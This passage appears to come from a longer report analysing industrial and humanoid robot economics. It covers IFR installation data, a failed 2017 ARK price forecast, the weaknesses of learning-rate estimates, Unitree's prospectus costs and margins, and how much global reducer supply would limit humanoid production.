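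All of the growth in 2025 was in China. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) reports 542,076 installations worldwide in 2024, with 295,045 in China and about 247,000 elsewhere. Installations outside China were again about 247,000 in 2025. American factories bought 12% more robots that year, but Japanese factories bought 19% fewer and German factories 8% fewer. The worldwide total had also barely changed between 2022, when it was nearly 553,000, and 2024.

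The IFR expects annual installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. This is growth of about 7.6% a year from 2025, a rate that would double installations in nine and a half years. The number of robots in use has been growing slightly faster, at 9% a year. At that rate, the world would have 100 million industrial robots in about 35 years.

(The 5 million is a calculation rather than a headcount. For every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years and assumes that owners scrap each robot on its twelfth birthday. If robots really last longer, there are more of them. The count also leaves out machines built for a single task and the wheeled carriers that move goods around warehouses.)

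### Why cheaper arms did not bring a boom

An employer deciding whether to buy a robot compares its price with a worker's pay, and by that measure robots became much cheaper. Pay per employee in rich countries more than doubled between 1990 and 2004. According to the UN's *Robot investments surge to record levels*, the price of a robot relative to pay fell by 73%, or by 89% after accounting for improved performance. Yet yearly installations rose only from 78,100 in 2001 to 98,700 in 2004. In the 17 countries that Graetz and Michaels studied, the number of robots per million hours worked rose by more than 150% between 1993 and 2007, but from a very low base, going from 0.58 to 1.48.

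*Robots and Employment*, a study of Japan, finds that falling prices increased the number of robots. It compares industries that rely on different kinds of robot, whose prices fell by different amounts. Something other than price must therefore have held the total down.

One reason is that the arm accounts for only about a third of the cost of a working system, according to an IFR estimate reported by Jurkat and colleagues. The rest goes on computers, software and surrounding equipment. If a system costs $99,000 and its arm costs $33,000, the buyer would still pay $66,000 even if the arm were free. If the arm's price halves over 15 years and nothing else changes, the system's cost falls 17%, to $82,500. That is a fall of 1.2% a year, compared with 4.5% for the arm.

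The IFR's price series leave out these other costs, so they can't show whether the cost of installation and programming rose or fell. The IFR says that easier programming and integration are now reducing deployment costs, but it gives no figure. If AI could halve the $66,000, the buyer would save as much as if the arm were free.

Deployment also depends on people who can install robots. Robots need cameras, grippers and a production process designed around them, and small firms seldom have engineers who can provide these. They hire specialist companies called system integrators, and Müller describes the supply of integrators as "quite often the bottleneck". The share of companies that use robots is still rather small. Cheaper arms and bigger robot factories would not relieve the shortage of people who know how to put robots to work.

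The differences between industries suggest that what robots could do mattered even more than what the system cost. Builders and carmakers in the same country faced similar prices for the same robot arm. Yet in 1993, according to Graetz and Michaels, makers of cars and other transport equipment had about 5.4 robots per million hours worked, while construction, mining, education and utilities had almost none. Over the next 14 years, transport equipment added another 8.1, while the median industry in their data added about 0.02. Robots could weld car bodies that always arrived in the same position, but whatever their price, they couldn't do much on building sites, where materials rarely arrive in the same position twice.

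Robot buyers are still concentrated in a few industries. By Müller's count, electronics took 24% of new robots in 2024 and car manufacturing took 23%. Robot use also varies widely by country. The IFR's *Press Releases* page for November 2026 gives South Korea 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, Germany 469 and the world 152. If factories everywhere had as many robots per worker as South Korea's, the world would need about seven times as many robots. The robot arms already on the market can evidently do far more factory work than they do now, at least in countries that make similar goods to South Korea's.

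Graetz and Michaels also found that industries that added the most robots had the largest gains in productivity, but that each extra robot contributed less. A factory automates its most suitable jobs first, so it needs cheaper or better robots to justify automating the rest.

The record of industrial robots is evidence against the idea that only price prevents catastrophes that require many robots. A large fall in price led to modest growth, because the robots could do few jobs and cost a lot to set up. But growth of 9% a year would be a poor guide to demand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, since demand would then come from building sites, kitchens and hospitals as well as car plants.

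### A forecast for 2025

In 2017 the investment firm ARK Invest, whose funds hold shares in automation companies, used Wright's law to forecast the price of industrial robots. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017) estimated that the cost of robots falls by roughly half with each doubling of cumulative output. On that basis, Korus expected robots to cost less than $11,000 by 2025. He also expected yearly sales to rise from about 380,000 to 3.4 million.

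ARK's starting sales figure, for 2017, is close to the IFR's count for that year, so the two seem to be counting the same kind of machine. ARK had expected sales to grow ninefold by 2025, but they grew by less than 60%, to just over 600,000 robots installed in factories that year.

The IFR's figures imply a much higher average price than ARK's. The IFR's *Press Releases* page for January 2026 valued the market for industrial robots at $16.7 billion. It doesn't give the year, but dividing by the latest full count at the time, 542,076 robots for 2024, gives an average of about $30,800. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025*, published a year earlier, gave $16.5 billion, or about $30,500 for each of the 541,302 robots of 2023. To reach ARK's price, the average would have had to fall by almost two thirds in 2025.

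That comparison is somewhat unfair to ARK, though. Korus expected a fall of 50% to 60%, so his starting price must have been about $22,000 to $27,500. In 2017 the average price was above that range in all five markets for which Jurkat and colleagues have figures, from about $29,000 in China to $79,000 in Germany. ARK was apparently pricing a cheaper type of robot, or leaving out something that the IFR includes. A fairer test is whether the average price fell by half.

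Their table has no worldwide average for 2017, but a rough estimate is possible. Asia bought about 280,000 robots that year, Europe 67,000 and the Americas 46,000. If all of Asia paid the roughly $29,000 that Chinese and South Korean buyers did, the Americas paid the North American average of $58,000, and Europe paid between the British average of $46,000 and the German average of $79,000, then the world average was between $35,000 and $41,000. The 2024 average of $30,800 is 12% to 25% lower. US consumer prices rose by about 28% over the same period, so after inflation the fall was roughly 30% to 40%.

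ARK was therefore wrong about the price, but not absurdly wrong if it meant inflation-adjusted dollars, which Korus doesn't specify. Its sales forecast was much worse. Korus based it on how demand had responded to price earlier in the 2010s, and assumed that a price fall of 50% to 60% would multiply sales by nine. The price forecast in turn depended on those sales, which were supposed to give makers the experience to lower prices. If sales had grown steadily to ARK's target, factories would have installed about 9 million robots between 2018 and 2024, but they installed only 3.3 million. Even if the true learning rate was 50%, makers would have gained much less experience than Korus expected, and prices would have fallen less.

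He criticised a rival forecast by the Boston Consulting Group that proved more accurate. The group expected a price of about $24,000 in 2025 because it thought the cost of materials would stop prices from falling further.

### Why learning rates are hard to pin down

Korus took his 50% from historical prices and output, but the same history can produce quite different learning rates, depending on which price one uses. Suppose that cumulative output doubled twice while the invoice price halved. The learning rate is then 1 − √0.5, or 29%. If the quality-adjusted price fell to a fifth over the same two doublings, the learning rate is 1 − √0.2, or 55%. Both rates are correct, but the higher one describes the cost of a given performance, so anyone who used it to predict invoice prices would expect far too large a fall.

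A change in the mix of robots sold can produce an apparent learning rate even if no robot becomes cheaper. Suppose half the world's robots sell for $60,000 and half for $30,000, for an average of $45,000. If the cheaper kind grows to three quarters of sales, the average drops to $37,500. Something like this probably happened in the decade before ARK's forecast, when Korus says robot prices fell by roughly 50%. In the figures from Jurkat and colleagues, the average price between 2007 and 2017 fell by 44% in China, 13% in North America, 9% in South Korea and 2% in Britain, and rose by 23% in Germany. None of the five averages fell by half, but a growing share of the world's robots went to China, where they were relatively cheap.

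Wright's law is about what a robot costs to make, but these figures are all prices. To address this, Korus looked at listed robot companies, whose gross margins had stayed fairly stable while prices fell. That is reasonable evidence that costs had fallen too. But prices and costs don't always move together. Prices rose in China in 2026, even though cumulative output was higher than ever and experience should have been pushing costs down.

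Even with perfect cost data, it would be hard to tell whether costs fell because output rose or because time passed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested several formulas on cost and output records for 62 technologies, using the data up to various past dates to predict later costs. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output, did best, but a rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well. Output in most of these industries had grown at a fairly steady rate, and under steady growth the two rules make the same predictions, so the records are weak evidence on whether building robots faster would make them cheap sooner.

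J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large the errors in such forecasts should be, in a 2016 paper called *How predictable is technological progress?* They treated the yearly change in the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks. If the shocks are independent of each other, the typical error of a forecast is

error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the root comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

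The average price of a robot in North America fell by about 2.4% a year between 1990 and 2017, with σ at around 0.078. Projecting that trend forward eight years gives a price of about $47,000 in 2025. The typical error is 0.25 in the logarithm of the price, which implies about a two-thirds chance of a price between $37,000 and $61,000. The chance of the price halving from its 2017 level, as ARK predicted for robots in general, would have been about one in 40.

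Those odds assume that the trend stays the same, but robot price trends have changed. The UN's prices fell more slowly after 1999 than before, and the Bank of Japan's index stopped falling in about 2010 after two decades of decline. Forecasts for a new kind of robot are even less certain because the price record is shorter. With three yearly price changes instead of 27, and shocks of the same size, the typical error eight years ahead rises from 0.25 to 0.42. If the forecast were $20,000, the price would then have a two-in-three chance of falling between about $13,000 and $30,000.

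## What humanoid makers' accounts show about price and cost

Published figures for industrial robots are almost all prices, because manufacturers seldom disclose what their machines cost to make. Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoids and four-legged robots, had to disclose both prices and costs when it applied to sell shares in Shanghai. According to Unitree's share prospectus (2026), its average humanoid sold for 72% less in 2025 than in 2023 but cost only about 16% less to make.

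Cost here means the materials, assembly labour and factory overheads of the robots sold in a given year. Unitree reports only a total cost for each type of robot, so the averages below are that total divided by the number sold. Gross margin is the share of the price left after these costs.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
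| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 43.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |

In 2025, the average humanoid cost about $9,000 to make and sold for about $24,500, at the August 2026 exchange rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

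Published counts of Unitree's humanoids differ, mostly because they measure different things. In 2025 the company built 5,716, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, since some customers had not accepted delivery by year-end. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* correctly gives both "exceeded 5,500" for shipments in 2025 and 5,632 for sales over three years. The 2024 sales figures differ because they come from different drafts. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which draws on a draft from March 2026, gives 410, while the May draft gives 412. Between the two drafts, Unitree corrected its 2024 revenue upwards by 400,000 yuan, roughly what two more humanoids would have brought in.

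### Where the price cuts came from

Between 2024 and 2025, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by about 94,000 yuan, while the average cost fell by about 19,000. The other 75,000 yuan, or four fifths of the price cut, came out of Unitree's gross profit on each robot. From 2023 to 2025, lower costs accounted for less than 3% of the fall in price.

Unitree says that humanoids were scarce in 2023, so the first five buyers paid a great deal, and that by 2025 it had many more competitors and chose to cut prices. The company's overall gross margin rose from 44% to 60% even though its margin on humanoids fell. This happened because its quadrupeds became more profitable and because humanoids, which still had the higher margin, grew from 2% of sales to 52%.

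The average cost of Unitree's quadrupeds fell by about 8,400 yuan over the two years and their average price by about 8,000, so the company passed nearly all of the saving on to customers. Unitree attributes the lower cost to better production methods and to lower purchasing costs as volumes grew.

### Apparent learning rates

The learning rate calculated from these figures using Wright's law varies widely with the product, the starting year and whether one uses price or cost. Cumulative humanoid sales rose from 5 at the end of 2023 to 5,632 at the end of 2025, or 10.1 doublings. The average cost in 2025 was 0.837 times that in 2023, so the apparent learning rate is 1 − 0.837^(1/10.1), or 1.7%.

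| | Doublings of cumulative sales | Rate from price | Rate from cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, 2023–2025 | 10.1 | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Humanoids, 2024–2025 | 3.8 | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| Quadrupeds, 2023–2025 | 2.7 | 8.3% | 16.8% |

(The quadruped count starts in 2022, when Unitree sold 2,403 according to Gasgoo. Unitree had sold some since 2017, and including them would mean fewer doublings and a higher rate. If it sold 3,000 before 2022, the rate from cost is about 20%.)

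None of the humanoid figures is a true learning rate, because the robots being sold changed. All five humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 were H1s, which are 180 centimetres tall and weigh about 47 kilograms. From 2024 its best-selling model was the G1, which is 132 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. In July 2025 Unitree added the R1, which weighs 25 kilograms.

Correcting for the change isn't straightforward, since the G1 is smaller than the H1 but more complicated. If every humanoid sold in 2025 was a G1, the cost per kilogram of robot rose by 12% from 2023, from about 1,560 yuan to 1,750, while the cost per limb joint fell by 31% to 42%. The H1 has 18 joints in its arms and legs, and the G1 has 22 to 26, depending on the version. The cost per kilogram matters more for a robot meant to carry heavy loads, and the cost per joint matters more for one meant to move like a person.

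Shared parts also make the learning rate harder to estimate. Unitree says its humanoids and quadrupeds share some components, so it had years of practice making parts of the humanoid before it sold one. Cumulative sales of all its robots rose only 3.2-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, which is 1.7 doublings, compared with 3.8 for humanoids alone. If all its robots are counted, the same fall in humanoid cost implies a learning rate of 15% rather than 7%.

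Even the quadruped averages depend heavily on which models sold. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* reports that Unitree sold 17,946 quadrupeds from January to September 2025, at an average price of 27,200 yuan. For the full-year average to reach 30,300 yuan, the roughly 5,100 sold in the last three months must have averaged about 41,000. Large industrial models, which cost several times as much as the consumer ones, probably made up more of its sales in those months, since Unitree is unlikely to have raised its prices by half.

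The quadruped cost figures are still the better guide to how experience might lower the cost of humanoids, because they cover tens of thousands of machines and a more settled design. The rate of 17% to 20% per doubling is close to the long-run figure for solar panels, but it comes from only two years of data, so extrapolating it over ten doublings would be unwise.

### What the advertised prices buy

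Unitree advertises humanoids for much less than the average buyer pays. *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), a newspaper account of the company's presentation to investors, lists starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,500) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) for the R1 Air.

Buyers of the cheapest versions, the basic G1 and the R1 Air, can't program them, which is what a serious user would most need to do. They can only choose from standard commands that make the robot walk, run, dance or interact with people. To install their own software or add hardware, they have to buy a more expensive "EDU" version. This is probably a large part of why the average humanoid sold for twice the G1's starting price.

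Hands are another difference between a cheap humanoid and a useful one. Unitree's specifications for the R1 list joints in the legs, arms, waist and head, but none in the hands. The G1 can use several kinds of hand. One with three fingers can hold about 500 grams, and one with five fingers, 20 joints and 94 touch sensors can hold up to 4.5 kilograms.

Unitree's robots are physically capable. An H1 ran 1,500 metres in 6 minutes 34 seconds in 2025, and in February 2026 two dozen G1s performed a martial arts routine on Chinese television that included somersaults and vaults over tables. No one controlled the robots during the performance, but the routine had been planned and trained in advance. Unitree's own general-purpose AI model is meant to let a robot understand a scene and decide what to do, but the company had not yet put it into its products on a large scale. It was testing one such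 model in its own factory, where robots assembled joint motors.

Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that its robots are still far from doing ordinary work. It describes the fine control and durability of robot hands as immature, and says that battery life and durability have not been proven at scale. It also says that human workers, industrial robots and other automatic equipment are better value in many industrial settings. A company trying to sell shares has good reason to disclose its risks fully, since investors could sue over a hidden one, but no reason to invent a weakness in its main product.

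Full-size humanoids intended for factories appear to cost much more. The prospectus also summarises the published results of UBTech, a Shenzhen competitor, which sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and earned 41.1% of its 2.0 billion yuan revenue from humanoids. That works out to about 762,000 yuan ($112,000) each, or 4.6 times Unitree's average. The true price may be lower, because the revenue could include smaller humanoids, software or installation. Another Chinese maker, Leju, sold 609 full-size and 301 smaller humanoids between 2023 and 2025. Its revenue from all products over those years was 368 million yuan, so its humanoids can't have averaged more than about 404,000 yuan each.

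Much less information is available about American makers. Unitree estimates that Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped around 150 humanoids in 2025, though neither company has confirmed this. It also notes that Tesla had not yet offered its Optimus to the public. The price a company announces for a robot it doesn't yet sell is weak evidence of the robot's cost, because the company isn't bound to sell at that price.

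### Who buys humanoids

Universities and research institutions remain the main customers for Unitree's humanoids, according to Gasgoo, and others buy them for teaching, performances and customer service. Industrial customers such as power and oil companies mostly use Unitree's four-legged robots, which inspect substations, chemical plants and mines. No single customer accounted for more than about 3% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, and 44% of its sales were abroad.

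These buyers' needs differ from an employer's. A laboratory developing software for humanoids needs a body that moves well and survives falls, even if it can't do useful work yet. A theatre needs a robot to work for only a few minutes at a time. Neither has to compare the robot's price with a worker's wage. Unitree's sales are therefore weak evidence about whether employers would buy humanoids at $24,500, or at any other price.

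The accounts do show how quickly a small manufacturer can grow. Unitree built ten times as many humanoids in 2025 as in 2024, using production machinery that had originally cost only 13 million yuan (about $1.9 million) in total. Workers, many of them supplied by outside contractors, assembled the robots by hand from parts largely made elsewhere. The company says it has no fixed production capacity because it can move workers between lines. An assembler like this can expand fast as long as its suppliers have parts to spare. Even so, Unitree shipped only about one humanoid for every 110 industrial robots installed in the world's factories that year.

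Unitree's growth slowed sharply in 2026. Its revenue rose by 333% in 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 it was only 68% higher than a year earlier. The company forecast an increase of 36% to 45% for the first half, which implies growth of only 20% to 34% in the second quarter. Profit before one-off items fell by 53% in the first quarter, mainly because of higher spending on research and advertising. If prices were falling, revenue would grow more slowly than the number of robots sold, but Unitree said that its selling prices had not changed much since December.

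Unitree blames the slowdown on a larger starting base, fading public excitement and stronger competition. It also warns that demand for renting robots, which had helped sales, may be temporary, and that a decline could set off a price war. It doesn't cite a shortage of parts, although memory chips had become much more expensive. So demand seems to have limited Unitree more than production capacity did, at least in early 2026.

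Exports suggest that the market was still sizeable. China Daily reports that China exported more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic" robots in the first half of 2026. The category probably includes robot dogs as well as humanoids, so the figure doesn't show how many of each were exported.

### How cheap a body could get

Competition alone could make humanoids considerably cheaper. If Unitree accepted the 38% gross margin that UBTech earned across all its products in 2025, its average humanoid would sell for about 98,000 yuan, or 41% less, with no improvement in manufacturing. Such a drop could happen only once, though it would look like rapid progress on a price chart.

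A company can't sell at the cost of materials and assembly for long, because it also has to pay for research, marketing and management. Excluding a one-off charge for employee shares, these expenses were about 20% of Unitree's revenue in 2025. Dividing them among its products in proportion to sales adds about 33,000 yuan to the cost of each humanoid, for a total of about 94,000 yuan ($13,900). The added cost per robot should shrink as output grows, since designing a robot costs the same whether the company builds a thousand or a million.

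The remaining cost is mostly parts and materials, which made up 82% of the cost of everything Unitree sold in 2025. Their share was higher for humanoids, and the average humanoid contained at least 50,000 yuan of them. Across all products, factory overheads were 10% of the cost and assembly labour was 8%, so robots that assembled other robots for free would save Unitree less than a tenth of its production cost. Much larger savings would have to come from its suppliers, through cheaper motors, gears and electronics.

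The R1 Air, one of Unitree's smaller humanoids, sells for 29,900 yuan, less than half the company's average cost per humanoid. Assuming that the price includes China's 13% sales tax, Unitree receives about 26,500 yuan. The company doesn't publish costs for individual models and could be selling this one at a loss to attract buyers. If it isn't, it can build a 25-kilogram body that walks and runs for less than $3,900.

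At the other end, if UBTech earned the same margin on humanoids as on everything else it sells, each of its full-size machines cost about 475,000 yuan ($70,000) to make. That is almost twenty times the other estimate, a much wider gap than any learning rate could explain over a couple of years. Size explains some of the gap. Stronger joints, better hands, small production runs and the work of fitting a robot to a particular factory probably contribute too, but the accounts don't list these separately.

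A large body may not need to cost nearly $70,000. The five H1s sold in 2023 cost about 73,200 yuan ($10,800) each, even though they were full-size and among the first that Unitree made. But five robots are too few to be conclusive, and the H1 was built to run and jump rather than to work a shift.

Cheap bodies would matter less if hands, sensors and computers made up most of the cost of a humanoid able to replace a factory worker, just as cheaper arms did little to lower the cost of a whole industrial robot system. The accounts don't show what those parts would cost or how long a body lasts in daily use. Lifespan affects the cost of an hour's work as much as the purchase price does, and it can't be inferred from a laboratory robot that is switched off for most of the week.

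Unitree's plans for the money from its share sale suggest that it considers its robots' ability the more serious obstacle. It intended to spend 2.02 billion yuan on AI models for robots, 1.11 billion on developing their bodies and, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), 624 million on a new factory. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, describes the spending on models as an attempt to solve the problem of commercial use.

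## Actuators and other parts: prices and supply

Parts make up most of the cost of making a humanoid, and the joints are the largest share. One Chinese company cut its average price for a common type of joint gear by 28% in two years, but the world now makes enough precision gears for at most about half a million humanoids a year.

### Where the money goes

Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects the cost of parts in 2035 for an advanced, adult-height humanoid and a smaller, entry-level one.

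| Share of parts cost | McKinsey, today | Roland Berger, advanced, 2035 | Roland Berger, entry-level, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | 46% | 41% |
| Hands | Counted under actuators and sensors | 13% | 9% |
| Frame | 5–10% | 18% | 21% |
| Battery and charging | 5–10% | 8% | 10% |
| Computer | 10–15% | 7% | 9% |
| Cameras and other sensors | 10–20% | 4% | 4% |
| Everything else | 10–15% | 4% | 6% |
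| Total | $30,000–150,000 | $11,000 | $3,900 |

(Roland Berger lists encoders, drives, torque sensors and bearings separately from motors and reducers. The table combines them, since all of them belong to the joints.)

Both firms sell consulting to manufacturers, and McKinsey's article urges parts suppliers to invest now. They therefore have a reason to exaggerate how many humanoids will be sold, but less reason to distort each part's share of the cost. The 2035 figures come from interviews and a market model, so they are much less certain than their precision suggests. Even McKinsey's lowest total for today is more than three times what Unitree's average humanoid cost to make.

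Actuators' share of the cost of parts also depends on how elaborate the rest of the robot is. *BOM Costs*, by the robot maker Humanoid, cites estimates from the market research firm Interact Analysis that actuators make up over 30% of the cost of parts in sophisticated humanoids and over 50% in simpler ones without dexterous hands or advanced sensors.

Cheap actuators alone therefore won't make a humanoid cheap. If a robot contains $50,000 of parts and actuators account for 40% to 60% of that, the other parts would still cost $20,000 to $30,000 even if the actuators were free. In very cheap robots, the computer can be the largest expense. AhaRobot's *Get Your Parts*, a shopping list for an open-source robot with arms on a base, prices the entire body at $990 and the computing equipment at $1,124.

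### How the gears and screws work

A planetary gearbox has a small "sun" gear in the middle, several "planet" gears around it, and a toothed ring around them. The motor turns the sun, the planets roll around the inside of the fixed ring, and the frame that holds the planets turns the limb. The reduction ratio is the number of teeth on the ring divided by the number on the sun, plus 1, so a ring with 80 teeth and a sun with 20 give 5 to 1. Larger reductions usually need several of these gear sets in a row.

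In a cycloidal gearbox, an off-centre crank pushes a disc with a wavy edge around the inside of a ring of pins. If there are 40 pins and the disc has 39 lobes, each turn of the crank turns the disc by one lobe, which gives a ratio of 39 to 1. Many lobes press on the pins at once, which helps the gearbox withstand heavy loads and shocks. The common industrial version, called an RV reducer, has a planetary stage before the cycloidal one, according to the share prospectus (2026) of Fine Motion, a Chinese maker of RV reducers.

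In a strain wave gear, an oval plug turns inside a thin-walled, flexible steel gear and pushes the gear's teeth into a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the flexible gear, so each turn of the plug moves the flexible gear by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the flexible gear, the ratio is 100 to 1 in a single compact stage. The thin wall has to bend twice on every turn without cracking, so the steel and its heat treatment matter as much as the shape of the teeth.

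Reducers need precision mainly to limit backlash, the small angle through which a joint can rock before the teeth meet. The draft listing document (2026) of Laifual, a Chinese maker of strain wave gears, gives typical backlash as 5 to 10 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) for planetary gearboxes, under 1 for RV reducers and under 0.5 for strain wave gears. If a hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, 10 arcminutes of play in the shoulder lets the hand move 1.7 millimetres, and half an arcminute lets it move less than a tenth of a millimetre. Play in the elbow and wrist adds to this. *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023), from Kollmorgen, which sells robot motors, rates planetary gearboxes poorly for backlash but well for cost and efficiency.

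Some humanoids also move their limbs with linear actuators, which push and pull like pistons. A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into that movement. Its threaded rollers sit between a central screw and a nut. They touch along many threads at once, so they can carry more load than the balls in an ordinary ball screw.

Leaderdrive (绿的谐波, 2026), a Chinese reducer maker that is moving into roller screws, says the main obstacle to mass-producing them is grinding the threads, which must be accurate to within micrometres. It says that only a few German and Japanese companies make suitable grinding machines in volume, and that they take 12 to 24 months to deliver one. Leaderdrive instead buys its machines from a Chinese company for 1.5 to 2 million yuan each, while a German model costs €600,000 to €1 million. Leaderdrive's controlling shareholders also control that supplier, and the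 Shanghai stock exchange had asked Leaderdrive to justify the purchases, so it had good reason to stress how hard the machines are to get elsewhere. If those delivery times are right, manufacturers facing a sudden rise in demand for roller screws would first have to wait for grinding machines.

### What reducers and joints cost

The best price records come from Chinese companies selling strain wave gears and complete joints.

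| Average price (yuan) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain wave gear, Laifual | 795 | – | 571 |
| Joint module, Leaderdrive | 9,529 | 7,050 | 4,884 |
| Rotary actuator, Leaderdrive | 6,939 | 2,803 | 5,040 |

The Laifual prices come from Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*, and the Leaderdrive prices are what the company charged unrelated customers. Average prices can be misleading. The average price of Leaderdrive's rotary actuators fell by 60% in one year and rose by 80% the next, almost certainly because customers bought different models. In 2024 one customer paid about 4,100 yuan per actuator and another paid about 9,100. The average price of the joint modules fell more steadily, but Leaderdrive sold only 110 of them to unrelated customers in 2023, so a change of models could explain much of that fall too.

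Laifual calls its price cuts strategic, meaning that it gave up profit to win customers. Its gross margin on reducers and other precision parts fell from 29.9% in 2023 to 24.6% in 2025, according to the financial chapter of its listing document. Applying those margins to its prices gives a cost per gear of about 557 yuan in 2023 and 431 yuan in 2025. Lower costs therefore explain a little over half of the price cut, a much larger share than at Unitree.

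Laifual Drive's cost per reducer continued to fall in 2026, to 351 yuan from 482 a year earlier, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Some of the fall came from selling more small reducers, but the company also credits larger volumes and better production methods. It says a faster way of cutting gears has reduced the machining time for core parts to under 15 minutes.

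Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, long the leading maker of strain wave gears, charges far more than its Chinese competitors. The listing document's industry chapter, which Laifual paid a consultancy to write, estimates units sold and revenue for each supplier of robot makers in China. Dividing revenue by units gives an average 2025 price of about 1,900 yuan ($280) for Harmonic Drive Systems, 960 yuan ($140) for Leaderdrive, and 570 to 650 yuan ($84 to $95) for Laifual and two other Chinese makers. The Japanese gears may be larger or last longer, so the prices aren't directly comparable. For a humanoid with 20 strain wave gears, the gears would cost about $5,600 at the Japanese price and $1,700 at Laifual's. Saving nearly $4,000 would matter a great deal for a robot with $10,000 of parts, but very little for one with $100,000 of parts.

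The chapter's sales figures imply that the average price of a robot's strain wave gear, across all suppliers in China, fell by about 7% to 10% a year between 2021 and 2025. They also imply that the price will fall by about another 30% by 2030 while cumulative shipments since 2021 grow tenfold, which is a learning rate of only about 10%.

There is no good public price series for planetary gearboxes, RV reducers or roller screws, or for the Japanese makers' products. Fine Motion says the average price of its main products fell faster than its costs in 2024, but it doesn't say by how much. It also reports that the Japanese leader, Nabtesco, went from 52% of China's RV reducer market in 2021 to 34% in 2024, so competition has probably pushed those prices down as well.

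Finished joints are still expensive to buy. Thirty of Leaderdrive's joint modules would have cost about 147,000 yuan in 2025, more than twice what Unitree spent to make a whole humanoid. McKinsey reports that most makers design their own actuators because no supplier yet sells suitable ones in large numbers.

### How many robots the parts supply allows

To find out which parts would run out first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number one humanoid needs. The lowest result is the most humanoids that could be built in a year at that output.

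The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and their model humanoid has six, which allows 500,000 robots. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and the robot has four, which again allows 500,000. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as companies built in 2025. The limits for other parts are higher:

| Part | Humanoids a year that present output would allow |
|---|---|
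| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would hardly strain their supply. All of these limits assume that humanoid makers get every part in the world, leaving none for existing customers such as makers of industrial robots. If existing customers kept half of the reducers, the limit would be 250,000.

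McKinsey considers strain wave gears one of the most likely bottlenecks and cycloidal gears easier to scale up, but in Denain and Rivière's table strain wave gears are the less scarce of the two. The difference may be due to estimates of how many strain wave gears the world makes. Denain and Rivière use 12 million a year, while MarketPublishers' *Global Robotic Harmonic Drive Reducers Market Research Report 2026* (2026) puts world production for robots at 1.65 million in 2024. The larger figure may include gears made for other machines, which robot makers could perhaps buy instead. If only 1.65 million a year were suitable, they would be enough for about 140,000 humanoids, at 12 per robot.

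The number of strain wave gears per robot is also uncertain. Laifual's listing document says that a humanoid uses about 20. But it also says that humanoids accounted for 11% of the 1.4 million strain wave gears shipped to robot makers in China in 2025, and that about 15,200 humanoids were shipped there. That works out to about ten per humanoid, close to the 12 that Denain and Rivière assume.

Whichever count is right, these limits would hardly affect a plan that needs 10,000 robots. On Denain and Rivière's figures, those robots would need 2% of one year's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. A plan that needs ten million humanoids would take 20 years of output at the present rate, so its timing depends mostly on how fast reducer makers can expand.

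### How fast reducer output could grow

Based on makers' current plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand suddenly soared, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They point out that a reducer plant is much easier to build than a chip factory, because reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms.

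Laifual's recent growth fits this view. It made 257,000 reducers in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, after opening a new factory in August 2025. It was using 95% of its capacity and had orders for over 400,000 reducers at the end of July, about six months' work. It planned to raise its monthly capacity from 64,800 to 80,000 by the end of the year. Leaderdrive, by contrast, had spare capacity in 2025, when it made about 434,000 reducers with equipment that could have made 640,000.

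Reducer makers are cutting prices, which they probably wouldn't do if reducers were already scarce. So the supply of parts seems likely to limit a future boom rather than today's production.

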